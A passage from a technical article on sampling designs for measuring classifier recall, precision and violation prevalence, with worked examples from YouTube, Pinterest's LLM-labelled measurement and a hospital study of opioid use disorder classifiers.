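A few strata are enough. Liu cites Cochran's advice to use no more than six or seven, and a later textbook's view that more than five to ten add little. In the 99,000-item example, a single stratum gives a standard error of 184, two strata (with the near and middle bands merged) give 121, and three give 112. Each added stratum also leaves fewer reviews for the others. With coarse strata, fewer videos also change stratum when engineers retrain the classifier, which makes it easier to combine results from different weeks.

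Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a case of too many strata in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used AI judges' scores to choose which answers people should assess. In one dataset with four groups of tasks, they divided each group into ten score bins, which made 40 strata. With 100 labels in total, 30 strata got only two labels each. Using five bins per group gave a more accurate estimate.

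The standard error also depends on where the bin boundaries are. Wei and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of items, which worked better than bins of equal width in their simulation of a comment filter, where about 4% of the comments let through were toxic. For rarer events, bins with equal numbers of items can be too coarse near the threshold. In the example, five such bins would put the 2,000 items near the threshold in the same bin as 17,800 others and raise the standard error under Neyman allocation from 112 to 133.

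Liu suggests the Dalenius–Hodges method, published in 1959. The reviewer cuts the scores into many narrow intervals, takes the square root of the number of items in each, and adds up these roots from one end of the scale to the other. The reviewer then sets the stratum boundaries so that they divide the total into equal parts. An interval with 10,000 items counts only ten times as much as one with 100, so the crowded low scores don't take up nearly all the strata.

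The method was designed for quantities that rise roughly in line with the score, but a violation rate may stay near zero and then climb steeply. A team with calibrated rates can compare candidate sets of boundaries directly by multiplying each stratum's size by its standard deviation and adding the results for each set. The set with the smallest sum is best, because the standard error under Neyman allocation is that sum divided by √n.

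### Keeping every region in the sample

To guard against bad estimates of the rates, YouTube's method can mix in some uniform sampling, a technique called defensive importance sampling. A fraction λ of the reviews ignores the scores, and the rest follows the estimated best design:

q = λ × (uniform sampling) + (1 − λ) × (score-based sampling)

Each reviewed item's weight is then at most 1/λ times what it would be in a uniform sample of the same size. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

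In the example, a λ of 0.2 changes the split from 170, 281 and 549 reviews to about 140, 245 and 615, and raises the standard error only from 112 to 113. Suppose earlier reviews had found no positives in the far band, so the team set its rate to zero. Neyman allocation alone would assign no reviews there, and the estimate would permanently omit 43.5 positives. With λ at 0.2, the far band still gets 176 reviews. The standard error is then about 157, higher than with correct rates but lower than with a random sample, and the estimate remains unbiased.

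*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) found similar effects with real data. The study used 121,070 distinct descriptions from tax filings to estimate how much of $126.4 billion in grants to US universities was for research. People had labelled a sample of 651 descriptions, and Koomullil replayed different review designs on those labels. One design favoured descriptions that covered a lot of money and that the model was likely to get wrong. With 100 reviews after a pilot, this design cut the typical error of the estimated total by a factor of 2.1 compared with choosing descriptions by money alone when the model was calibrated, but did worse than choosing by money alone when it was not.

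The intervals also missed the true total too often when some descriptions had almost no chance of selection. Setting a minimum chance for every description made these misses less frequent and reduced, but didn't remove, the damage from poor calibration.

Overconfident scores are especially harmful when they guide how labels are allocated. Liu and colleagues tested allocation on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, with 250 labels for each system's 1,000 answers. They divided the answers into ten score bins and allocated labels using the scores to predict how mixed each bin would be. Compared with sampling every bin at the same rate, the effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

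In the worst case, the scores in the top bin were almost 1, which implied little uncertainty, so the formula cut the bin's labels from 25 to five. But people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported by their evidence, and with fewer labels the bin added about six times as much to the variance. When the researchers made the judges' probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests.

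Like Fogliato and colleagues, they recommend starting with proportional sampling, but in the 99,000-item example it lowers the standard error only from 184 to 179. For a rare event, a team has to sample unequally to gain much, and mixing in uniform reviews is an easy way to limit the risk of doing so.

### Fifteen reviews for 5,861 revisions

Even a stratum with some reviews can have far too few. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that security teams use to search computer logs for signs of attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alerts in certain circumstances. The researchers wrote a program to find these changes, and it flagged 1,642 of 8,234 revisions.

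The measurement of the program's recall used 15 revisions from each of four unflagged strata, although one stratum was 80 times the size of another. One author labelled the revisions without seeing the maintainers' explanations and could not decide some cases.

| What the program detected | Revisions | Decided reviews | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the exclusions | 5,861 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
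| A rewrite with no net change | 354 | 9 | 3 | 118 |
| An exclusion removed | 304 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A broader rule with a new safeguard | 73 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

About 83% of the flagged revisions were correct, or roughly 1,359 of the 1,642. With an estimated 133 misses, recall is 1,359/1,492, or 91%. But this estimate assumes a miss rate of zero in the largest stratum, because the 13 decided reviews there found no misses. The 95% upper limit on that rate is 21%, or about 1,200 missed exclusions, which would lower recall to about 50%. If all 15 reviews had been decided and found no misses, the limit would still have been 18%.

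The true rate is probably much lower than that. The program compares the text of each rule before and after a revision, and it can hardly miss a new exclusion when the set of exclusions hasn't changed. This conclusion rests on how the program works, and the sample adds little evidence for it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give recall as a point estimate, with a separate interval for each stratum, because they think a single interval would imply too much precision.

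If about 300 reviews of the largest stratum had found no misses, the upper limit on its miss rate would have fallen to 1%, or 59 misses, which would reduce recall only to about 88%. Fifteen reviews was a reasonable number for the smallest stratum, where they covered a fifth of the revisions.

### Calculating the estimate and its interval

When a computer draws each video independently with its own chance of selection, the number drawn from a score band varies. Suppose the plan calls for 170 reviews near the threshold, but 185 videos are drawn and 19 are positive. Dividing 19 by the planned 170 gives a rate of 11.2%, while dividing by the actual 185 gives 10.3%. Using the actual number is called post-stratification, and it removes chance imbalances in the sample, as Yahoo's known k does.

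Post-stratification also helps when some reviews are late. YouTube may review the highest-scoring videos first to remove bad ones quickly, so low-scoring videos are more likely to lack a verdict when the team calculates its estimate. If half of the far band's 549 reviews in the example were missing, an estimate that divided the weighted total by the number of finished reviews would average about 443 missed positives instead of 344. Post-stratification corrects this overestimate if late and finished reviews within a band have the same violation rate. It can't help if violations take longer to confirm, in which case Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

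The confidence interval is harder to get right. In the example, the 549 reviews of the far band would find no positives in about three out of four samples. That band then appears to contribute no uncertainty, and the calculated standard error falls from 112 to roughly 77. In Liu's simulation with 1,000 reviews, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when the low-risk group contained no positives. In another simulation, with five strata, ordinary intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000.

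The Agresti–Coull method can badly overstate the rate of a rare event. If 549 reviews of the far band find no positives, the method adds two positives and two negatives, which gives an estimated rate of 2/553. That implies about 315 missed positives, when the true number is 43.5.

YouTube instead uses the stratified Wilson interval, which Yan and Su, in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, proposed in 2010. It calculates a Wilson interval for each stratum and adds up the lower ends and the upper ends, weighted by each stratum's share of the population. Adding full 95% intervals would make the total too wide, because the strata are unlikely all to err in the same direction. The method therefore replaces z = 1.96 with a smaller value:

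z′ = z × √(Σ aₕ²vₕ) / Σ aₕ√vₕ

where aₕ is the stratum's share of the population and vₕ is its estimated variance, p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ)/nₕ.

If reviewers find 17 positives among 170 items near the threshold, 3 among 281 in the middle and none among 549 far away, the estimate is 307 missed positives. The ordinary interval runs from 157 to 457, and the stratified Wilson interval from about 190 to 820. The higher upper end is more realistic, since 87,000 items could contain several hundred positives even if 549 reviews find none. In Liu's simulations, the stratified Wilson interval contained the true rate slightly more often than the nominal 95%.

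The weights are worth checking when software calculates the stratified Wilson interval. An estimate for the whole collection needs the strata's actual shares as weights, here about 2%, 10% and 88%. If the user supplies no weights, the R function *ci_prop_wilson_strata*, for example, sets them to make the interval narrow.

None of these intervals allows for reviewers' mistakes, because the published method assumes that reviewers are always right. Mistakes matter most in the far band, where each reviewed item represents about 158 others. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless item in 500 as a violation, they would add about 174 false positives to the estimate for that band, four times the number of real violations. The prevalence effect may also lead them to overlook real violations. A second, blind review of every positive from the far band takes very little work and addresses the false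 positives, but it doesn't recover violations the first reviewers missed.

### Using scores inside other strata

The designs so far use the score to form strata and then sample at random within each one. In work published in January 2026, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro studied stratified importance sampling, which forms strata from any convenient feature, such as the predicted class or the version of the model, and uses the score to choose items within each stratum. They applied it to estimating a classifier's overall error rate. Each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its size, and the estimate is

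error rate = Σⱼ wⱼ × average of (zᵢ × pᵢ/qᵢ) over the reviewed items in stratum j

Here wⱼ is the stratum's share of all items, and zᵢ is 1 if the classifier got item i wrong and 0 otherwise. The item's actual chance of being selected is qᵢ, and pᵢ is what that chance would be if its stratum were sampled evenly, so pᵢ/qᵢ acts as a sampling weight.

The estimate is unbiased if every item has some chance of selection, the draws are independent and the weighted results have a finite variance. It is more precise than ordinary stratified sampling when choosing by score lowers the variance within strata on average, even if it raises the variance in some of them.

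The comparison with importance sampling without strata involves a trade-off. Fixing the number of reviews in each stratum removes some chance variation, but it also prevents the score from sending more reviews to strata with many errors. (The formula that the paper gives for this trade-off is exact only if plain importance sampling would give each stratum its proportional share anyway.)

The researchers tested the method on six datasets. In the selection below, an efficiency of 2 means each label is worth two labels from a simple random sample.

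| Dataset | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Stratified importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Proprietary, 0.44% errors | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary, 0.44% errors | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

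The combination usually did best and was most useful as protection against a poor score. In the breast cancer data, choosing by score alone did worse than choosing at random, but adding strata made it better than random. The combination did clearly worse than importance sampling alone in one test on another set of handwritten digits, with an efficiency of 2.20 compared with 3.44. For the proprietary data with 2,500 labels, the results are too close to tell which of the two methods is better.

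These gains may be hard to reproduce. The chance of selection was proportional to the score raised to a power, which ranged from 0.25 to 1 across the published results. A power of 0.5 gives the square-root rule if the score is a calibrated chance of error. A team without labels can't tell which power suits its classifier, but 0.5 seems the natural starting point.

The method also works poorly when the strata are themselves score bands, because it allocates reviews proportionally. In the 99,000-item example, it would send 88% of the reviews to the far band. Choosing items by score within each band could recover only part of the gain that Neyman allocation achieves by moving reviews between bands.

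Marchant and Rubinstein's adaptive method updates the selection probabilities after each batch. On the MNIST digits, it had an efficiency of 10.3 with 100 labels and 12.8 with 1,400, higher than stratified importance sampling at both sizes. They recommend small batches because frequent updates tend to make the estimate more precise. This suits a team whose reviewers work continuously, but not one that sends out a single batch and waits for the results.

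### Errors near the threshold and confident errors

Score bands also help reviewers understand errors, because errors at different distances from the threshold tend to need different fixes. Errors close to the threshold mostly reflect where it is set. In the example, lowering the threshold to include the near band would catch 200 more positives and raise recall from 69% to 87%, but it would also add 1,800 false alarms and cut precision from 77% to 32%. By reviewing items in the near band, the team can estimate this trade-off and see whether the items are ambiguous or the written policy is unclear.

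Confident errors have scores so far from the threshold that no sensible change to it will fix them. A violating video with a score near zero may be of a kind absent from the training data, or its maker may have learned to evade the classifier. Catching such videos requires new training examples or a different detection method. One such miss can be more informative than dozens of borderline cases because it points to a kind of video that the classifier fails to detect.

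Misses in the far band are also hard to find, since reviewers would have to read 2,000 items on average for each one. To study these errors, a team can search more directly, for instance by checking users' complaints or looking for items that resemble a known miss. Items found this way have no known probability of selection, so the team should leave them out of the estimate.

The same division works for flagged items. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 flagged items scored just above the threshold and half of them are positive, while the other 600 scored well above it and 95% of them are positive. Neyman allocation multiplies 400 by 0.5 and 600 by 0.218, which gives 200 and 131. With 200 reviews, about 121 go to the items just above the threshold and 79 to the rest. The standard error of precision is then 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random sample of the same size. The square-root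 rule would assign about 65 and 135 reviews instead, so it shouldn't replace Neyman allocation for flagged items.

Of the 230 false positives in this example, 200 are just above the threshold. Raising the threshold to exclude that band would increase precision to 95% but lower recall to 51%. The other 30 are confident false positives. They may come from a misleading cue, such as a watermark or a word that often appears in violations, or from a mistake in the reviewers' guidelines. They are easier to find than confident misses, because one in 20 confident flags is a false positive. A team that needs every example can read all 600 confident flags, whereas finding all the confident misses would mean reading 87,000 items.

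## Pinterest: giving more reviews to widely seen and riskier content

YouTube's method chooses videos for review mainly by classifier score. Pinterest also considers how often people see each item, because violating content does more harm when more people see it. It therefore estimates the share of views that go to violating content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had run daily for over a year on several policies.

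### From view counts to a daily estimate

The system covers every item that had at least one view that day. If Cⱼ is the number of views of item j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, the quantity to estimate is

violating share of views = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Each item's chance of selection depends on a weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

where sⱼ is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk matter, and ε is a small positive number that gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, only views count. With both at 1, the chance is roughly proportional to views times score. New items without a score get the day's median score.

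To draw m items from tens of millions, a computer picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −ln(U)/w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the m items with the lowest results. Doubling an item's weight halves its result on average, so items with high weights are more likely to be selected.

A language model then labels the sampled items. It receives the picture or video frames, the title and a policy description that experts have reviewed, and returns a label with a short reason. Before Pinterest launches a measurement, the model has to meet a minimum standard on items that policy experts have labelled. After the launch, people check a random subset of each day's sample.

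The estimate divides each result by the item's chance of selection p:

estimate = Σ (CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ/pᵢ)

When ν = 1, an item's views don't affect its weight, because items with more views are already sampled more often. Each item's weight is then proportional to 1/(s^γ + ε). With γ = 1 and a tiny ε, an item with a score of 0.8 gets one-eighth the weight of one with a score of 0.1. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The system calculates the standard error from how much the weighted results vary within the sample.

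### What the risk score adds

Pinterest keeps the actual violation rates secret, but Dobi and colleagues report how much the score helped in three policy areas:

| Policy area | Labels per day | Violating share of the sample, compared with sampling by views alone | Smallest detectable change from week to week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times | 6.5% |
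| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times | 5.0% |

The last column gives the relative change that the system would detect 80% of the time. Detecting changes this small takes at least 530 to 900 violating items in each day's sample, according to the paper's formula. Dobi and colleagues call the formula a best case because it treats the days as independent. They also say that in many policy areas, changes in labelling quality and in the mix of topics cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does.

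Finding 11 times as many violations improves the estimate's precision by much less than a factor of 11, as at YouTube. If Pinterest's score were a calibrated probability, sampling in proportion to views times score would give no more precision than sampling by views alone. The square-root rule would instead set γ to 0.5.

Raw scores are usually not calibrated, in which case γ = 1 can work well. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, with a noisy score that averaged 0.8 for violating items and 0.2 for the others. With those settings and γ = 1, choosing items by score as well as views makes each label as informative as about 3.6 labels chosen by views alone, and roughly halves the width of the interval. With γ = 0.5, each label would be only as informative as about 2.1 labels chosen by views alone.

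The paper also gives a rule of thumb for the margin of error, based on the "effective sample size", which falls as the weights become more unequal. In the simulation, this rule counts each label as only 0.38 of a label, so it wrongly predicts an interval 1.6 times as wide as with views alone. The true interval is about half as wide as with views alone. The rule assumes that the weights are unrelated to violations, but Pinterest deliberately chooses weights that are related to them. The full interval formula doesn't have this problem.

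### Allocating reviews by harm and cost

Pinterest's use of views is a special case of risk-based allocation, which gives more reviews to items whose misclassification would do more harm. Suppose one violation in stratum h does Lₕ units of harm and one review there costs cₕ. The estimated total harm is the sum of Lₕ times the estimated number of violations in each stratum, and its variance is

Σₕ Lₕ²Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ

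As in Yahoo's plan, extra reviews should lower the variance equally in every stratum, but now per unit of cost. This happens when

nₕ ∝ Lₕ × Nₕ × Sₕ / √cₕ

If all the harms and costs are equal, this is Neyman allocation. The version with costs but no harm weights is a standard theorem in Cochran (1977), *Sampling Techniques*, and statistical software such as SAS's SURVEYSELECT procedure can calculate it. The formula divides by the square root of the cost per review, so a stratum whose reviews cost four times as much gets half as many, if the strata are otherwise alike.

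In an invented example, a platform checks two policy areas. In one, 5% of 100,000 posts are spam. In the other, 0.2% of 20,000 posts contain threats of violence. The platform decides that one threat does as much harm as 50 spam posts. A spam review takes one minute, a threat review takes four, and the reviewers have 4,000 minutes in total. The table compares risk-based allocation with plain Neyman allocation, which ignores harm and time per review. Neyman allocation is scaled so that both use the same total time.

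| | Plain Neyman | Risk-based |
|---|---|---|
| Spam reviews | 3,436 | 784 |
| Threat reviews | 141 | 804 |
| Threats found on average | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Standard error, spam posts (true number 5,000) | 372 | 778 |
| Standard error, threats (true number 40) | 75 | 32 |
| Standard error, total harm (true value 7,000) | 3,781 | 1,757 |

The risk-based plan more than halves the standard error for total harm but doubles it for the number of spam posts. It still estimates the number of threats poorly, because only one or two turn up in 804 reviews. To estimate that number much better, the platform would also have to divide the threat posts into score bands.

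The harm weights are the least certain part of the calculation. In *Hard Questions*, a post for Facebook, Schultz (2018) defined the total impact of bad content as its views times the impact of each view. Schultz conceded that Facebook could not compare the impact of, say, terrorist propaganda and hate speech in numbers, and could only rank kinds of harm by priority. But the weights don't have to be exact. If one threat counted as 20 spam posts instead of 50, the plan would include 621 threat reviews, and if it counted as 100, the plan would include 891.

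Where the weight enters the formula matters more. Longford (2006), in *Sample Size Calculation for Small-Area Estimation*, multiplies each variance by a priority, which makes the number of reviews proportional to the square root of the priority. A harm weight applies to each violation, so it is squared in the variance, and the number of reviews is proportional to the weight itself. If the platform mistakenly multiplied the variance by 50 instead of 50 squared, it would plan only 367 threat reviews.

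### Minimum quotas for small, severe categories

*Implementing Safety by Design*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety staff, notes that the most severe harms are generally less common than milder ones such as spam. Allocating reviews by category size can therefore leave a severe category with almost none. A team that can't agree on harm weights can instead set a minimum number of reviews for each category.

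To apply minimums, the team calculates the Neyman allocation, raises any stratum below its minimum to that minimum, and divides the remaining reviews among the other strata by the same rule. It repeats this until no stratum falls short. Some small strata may also have a maximum, since reviewers can't read more items than exist. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak prove in *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (2023) that the allocation is optimal if the team recalculates which strata to hold at their maximums each time it fixes more strata at their minimums. They have published software for this method.

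In the example, a minimum of 300 threat reviews would take 1,200 minutes and leave 2,800 minutes for spam. If reviewers found no threats in the 300, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1%, or 200 threats, compared with about 430 if they found none in 141 reviews. The standard error of the total number of violations would rise by 9%, from 379 to 415. The minimum causes no bias as long as the estimate uses the correct sampling weights.

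Setting minimums for more categories quickly makes the other estimates less precise. Three severe categories with the same minimum would take 3,600 of the 4,000 minutes, and the standard error for spam would nearly triple. Longford gives a similar warning about a planned survey of 10,000 people in Switzerland's 26 cantons. Interviewing 385 people in every canton would raise the standard error of the national average from 0.100 to 0.143, about as much as halving the sample would.

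*Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada* (Hidiroglou, 2025) describes one compromise between the two extremes, which raises each stratum's size or importance to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives Neyman allocation when importance is the stratum's total, and a power of 0 gives each stratum about the same relative precision. Michael Bankier, who proposed the method in 1988, recommended a power of 0.3 or 0.5.

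### Random selection and hand-picked cases

A risk-based sample is still a random sample, so sampling weights can correct for the unequal chances of selection. But if a moderator hand-picks 50 posts that look especially bad and 45 violate the policy, nobody can say how many other posts those 45 represent.

If the moderator finishes their list of posts before the random draw, the team can still use it by treating it as a separate stratum, reviewing all of it, and adding 45 violations to the total. The team then samples the remaining posts at random. Statistics Canada similarly surveys all very large businesses and samples the smaller ones. But a team that reviews only the moderator's list learns nothing about the posts the moderator overlooked.

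### When the risk score misses a kind of violation

Pinterest's risk scores come from the same models that enforce its policies. If those models don't recognise a new kind of banned content, they will give it low scores, and the sample will contain little of it. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* that a company that uses its own enforcement signals to measure violations risks "grading our own homework" and underestimating the violations.

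Dobi and colleagues reply that the score only affects which items the system selects, while the language model decides which of them violate the policy. The weighted total therefore stays unbiased if every item has a known chance of selection above zero, a condition that *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2026) sets out. The total from a single sample can still be far off. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) points out that the variance can be very large when some items have a very small chance of selection.

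Suppose a million items each have the same number of views. Of these, 10,000 have a risk score of 0.5, and 3,000 of those are violations. The other 990,000 have a score of 0.001, but 1,000 of those are violations of a new kind, so there are 4,000 violations in total. The next table shows what happens with 10,000 labels, assuming the labels are correct and the logs give the total number of views.

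| Design | Low-score items in the sample | Items that each low-score violation represents | Chance of finding no low-score violation | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views only (γ = 0) | 9,900 | 100 | under 0.01% | 631 |
| Views × score (γ = 1, ε near 0) | 1,653 | 599 | 19% | 775 |
| Views × square root of score (γ = 0.5, ε near 0) | 8,158 | 121 | 0.03% | 369 |
| Views × (score + 0.01) | 6,811 | 145 | 0.1% | 391 |

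Sampling by views times score does worse here than ignoring the score. About one sample in five contains none of the new violations, and the estimate is then close to 3,000, with an interval of only about 2,900 to 3,100. If a sample contains one, the estimate jumps by 599. Dobi and colleagues see in practice that a few heavily weighted items can sway the daily figure, especially when violations are very rare. They keep the details of every sampled item so that people can check such cases.

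Either of the last two designs reduces the problem. Raising ε to 0.01 halves the standard error, and YouTube's method of mixing in uniform sampling has a similar effect. In the simulation by Dobi and colleagues, ε was only 0.000001, which makes the estimate unbiased in theory but gives almost no protection against a blind spot. Marchant and Rubinstein also set a minimum sampling probability in their adaptive method, so that an early mistake in the model can't permanently exclude an item.

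When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, it checks whether its estimates depend on the score. It makes estimates with the old score, the new score and sometimes no score, and confirms that they agree within their margins of error. The comparison with the no-score sample, which is drawn using views alone, is the most useful because the old and new scores may both miss the same new content. No sampling design helps if the language model also fails to recognise that content.

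### Errors by the language model

Machine labelling makes daily estimates affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that it costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times as fast. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, report a saving of more than 30-fold compared with a majority vote of three people.

Dobi and colleagues consider the language model on a par with human reviewers because its accuracy is within about 3.2% of theirs and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is within about 0.5%. These differences match those that Tian and colleagues report between GPT-4.1 and one non-expert reviewer on adult content. In that comparison, though, GPT-4.1 caught 9 percentage points more of the violations than the reviewer did, but its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, was 20 points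 higher. The F1 scores barely reflect this difference because the test set had similar numbers of violating and harmless items. Harmless items vastly outnumber violations on the platform, so the false-positive rate matters far more there.

If the model catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless content, a true rate θ produces a measured rate of

rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, r is 90% and f is 0.5%. The measured rate is then 0.59%, almost six times the true rate. More labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Changes would also be harder to detect. A 20% fall in true violations would lower the measured rate by only 3%, which is less than the smallest change Pinterest expects to detect in any of its three policy areas.

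Solving for θ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

Pinterest can apply this correction but prefers to leave the main figure uncorrected and monitor r and f. For rare violations, the correction requires a very precise estimate of f. If experts checked 2,000 harmless items and found that the model had wrongly flagged ten of them, the 95% interval for f would be about 0.3% to 0.9%. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.35%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate of f for one film catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

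The error rates must also come from content similar to what is being measured. Tian and colleagues deliberately fill their expert-labelled set with rare and borderline cases, which is useful for comparing models. The false-positive rate on those cases is probably much higher than on ordinary pictures, so using it in the formula would correct too much.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative that uses human labels on part of the actual sample. The simplest version subtracts the model's average error on that part from the measured rate. This doesn't require separate estimates of r and f, but a small random subsample still contains too few errors to correct a rare-event rate precisely.

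A more efficient design treats the language model as another classifier, with its flagged and unflagged items as separate strata. At the rates above, the model would flag about 59 items in a views-only sample of 10,000, and only nine of those would be real violations. Experts could read all 59, which would lower the estimate from 0.59% to 0.09%. They would also need to sample the unflagged items for violations the model missed.

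## Opioid use disorder records: comparing two classifiers on one enriched sample

*Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder* (Molina, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with a set of rules that a San Francisco hospital already used to find emergency patients with the disorder. Physicians labelled the records. The researchers chose which records to review by the rules' output alone, so the two classifiers' results need different treatment.

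### The sample and its 117 cases

The rules flagged a visit if it had any one of several signs, such as a diagnosis code, a prescription for methadone or buprenorphine, a urine test positive for fentanyl, or the word "heroin" in the notes. The language model, GPT-4.1, classified each visit as yes or no based on its notes.

Between January 2023 and October 2024, adults made 70,880 emergency visits to the hospital, and the rules flagged 5,701 of them (8%). The researchers randomly sampled 201 of the flagged visits and 101 of the 65,179 unflagged ones, so each flagged visit in the sample represents about 28 visits and each unflagged one about 645. Two emergency physicians read each patient's whole chart, including notes from other health systems, without seeing either classifier's output. They agreed on 291 of the 302 patients (a kappa of 0.92, with an interval from 0.88 to 0.97), and a third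 physician settled the other 11. In the end, 117 patients were judged to have the disorder.

The published results fit only one way of combining the two classifiers' answers:

| Flagged by | Visits reviewed | With the disorder | Estimated visits in all | Estimated with the disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 98 | 89 | 2,780 | 2,524 |
| Rules only | 103 | 27 | 2,921 | 766 |
| Language model only | 1 | 1 | 645 | 645 |
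| Neither | 100 | 0 | 64,534 | 0 |
| Total | 302 | 117 | 70,880 | 3,935 |

### Which measures need weights

The 201 flagged visits are a random sample of everything the rules flagged, so the rules' precision is 116/201, or 58%, without weighting. Their recall also depends on the unflagged visits, so it is calculated with weights and comes to 3,290/3,935, or 84%.

The language model wasn't used to form the two groups, and it flagged visits in both, so all of its measures need weights, including precision. Here weighting changes its precision only from 91% to 92%. But if the model had wrongly flagged just one of the 100 visits in the last group, its unweighted precision would have fallen to 90% and its weighted precision to 78%.

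The next table gives the published weighted results with their 95% intervals. Specificity is the share of patients without the disorder whom the classifier does not flag.

| Measure | Rules, unweighted | Rules, weighted | Model, unweighted | Model, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 58% | 58% (51% to 64%) | 91% | 92% (85% to 96%) |
| Recall | 99% | 84% (42% to 97%) | 77% | 81% (70% to 88%) |
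| Specificity | 54% | 96% (96% to 97%) | 95% | 99.6% (99.3% to 99.8%) |

These data can't show whether the rules or the model has better recall, although the paper reports "slightly higher sensitivity" for the rules. The rules alone caught 27 cases and the model alone caught one. With weights, the 27 cases represent 766 visits and the single case represents 645, and the difference in recall has a p-value of 0.86. A test on the raw counts would make the rules seem far better, because it would put the probability of so lopsided a result by chance below one in a million.

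The evidence that the model has higher precision is much stronger. Molina and colleagues therefore suggest running the rules first and then applying the model to what they flag, which might reduce false alarms "while preserving case detection". By the first table, this would roughly halve the number of alerts, from 5,701 to 2,780. It would also discard 27 of the 116 cases the rules had found in the sample, lowering recall from 84% to 64%. Some of these losses might be avoidable, because the model was given only notes from the visit and no procedure notes. One case it missed was mentioned in an anaesthetist's procedure note, and others were in notes from other health systems.

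Evaluations of AI systems use similar samples. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares automated judges with human raters on samples selected partly based on the judges' verdicts. It avoids reporting accuracy because accuracy would mostly reflect the sampling choices, "whereas precision is unaffected by them". That is true if all the flagged items had the same chance of selection. A team that takes seven flagged items from every setting, regardless of its size, needs to weight the items to calculate precision across all the settings.

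### One missed case and a wide interval

The interval for the rules' recall runs from 42% to 97%, and nearly all of that width comes from the one case the physicians found among the 101 unflagged visits. Estimated recall would have been 100% if they had found none and 72% if they had found two. The first two physicians disagreed on about one record in 27, so a single mistaken verdict could easily have added a false case or missed a real one.

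The researchers chose the sample size to include at least 100 patients with the disorder. The sample included 117, but 116 of them were in the flagged group and so provide no information about how many cases the rules miss. The best split for estimating the rules' recall, by Yahoo's formula, would have been about 24 flagged and 278 unflagged visits, and even that would have narrowed the interval only to about 60% to 95%. The physicians would have had to read about 740 unflagged records to estimate recall to within 10 points.

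The model's interval for recall, 70% to 88%, is too narrow. The model happened to catch the one heavily weighted case, so the usual formula gives little uncertainty for the unflagged group. If the model had missed that case, its estimated recall would have been 64%, below the lower end of the interval. The formula also assumes that the visits neither classifier flagged include no cases, because the physicians found none in 100. By the rule of three, up to 3% of those visits, or about 1,900, could involve the disorder. If 3% did, the model's recall would be about 54%.

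### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

The rules' unweighted recall of 99% is another example of verification bias, so called because the classifier's output affects which patients' true status is verified. Suppose a classifier flags 300 of 10,000 patients, and 60% of the flagged patients and 0.5% of the other 9,700 are cases. It catches 180 cases and misses 48.5, so its recall is 79%. If reviewers read 150 records from each group, they find on average 90 cases among the flagged patients and 0.75 among the unflagged ones. The unweighted recall is then 90/90.75, or 99%.

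Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It is equivalent to Yahoo's recall formula, but uses the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, N₁ and N₀, instead of their ratio. If p₁ and p₀ are the shares of reviewed patients in each group who are cases, then

recall = p₁N₁/(p₁N₁ + p₀N₀)

In the example this is 180/(180 + 48.5), or 79%. The formula is Bayes' theorem applied to the two groups, and with simple random samples it gives the same answer as sampling weights.

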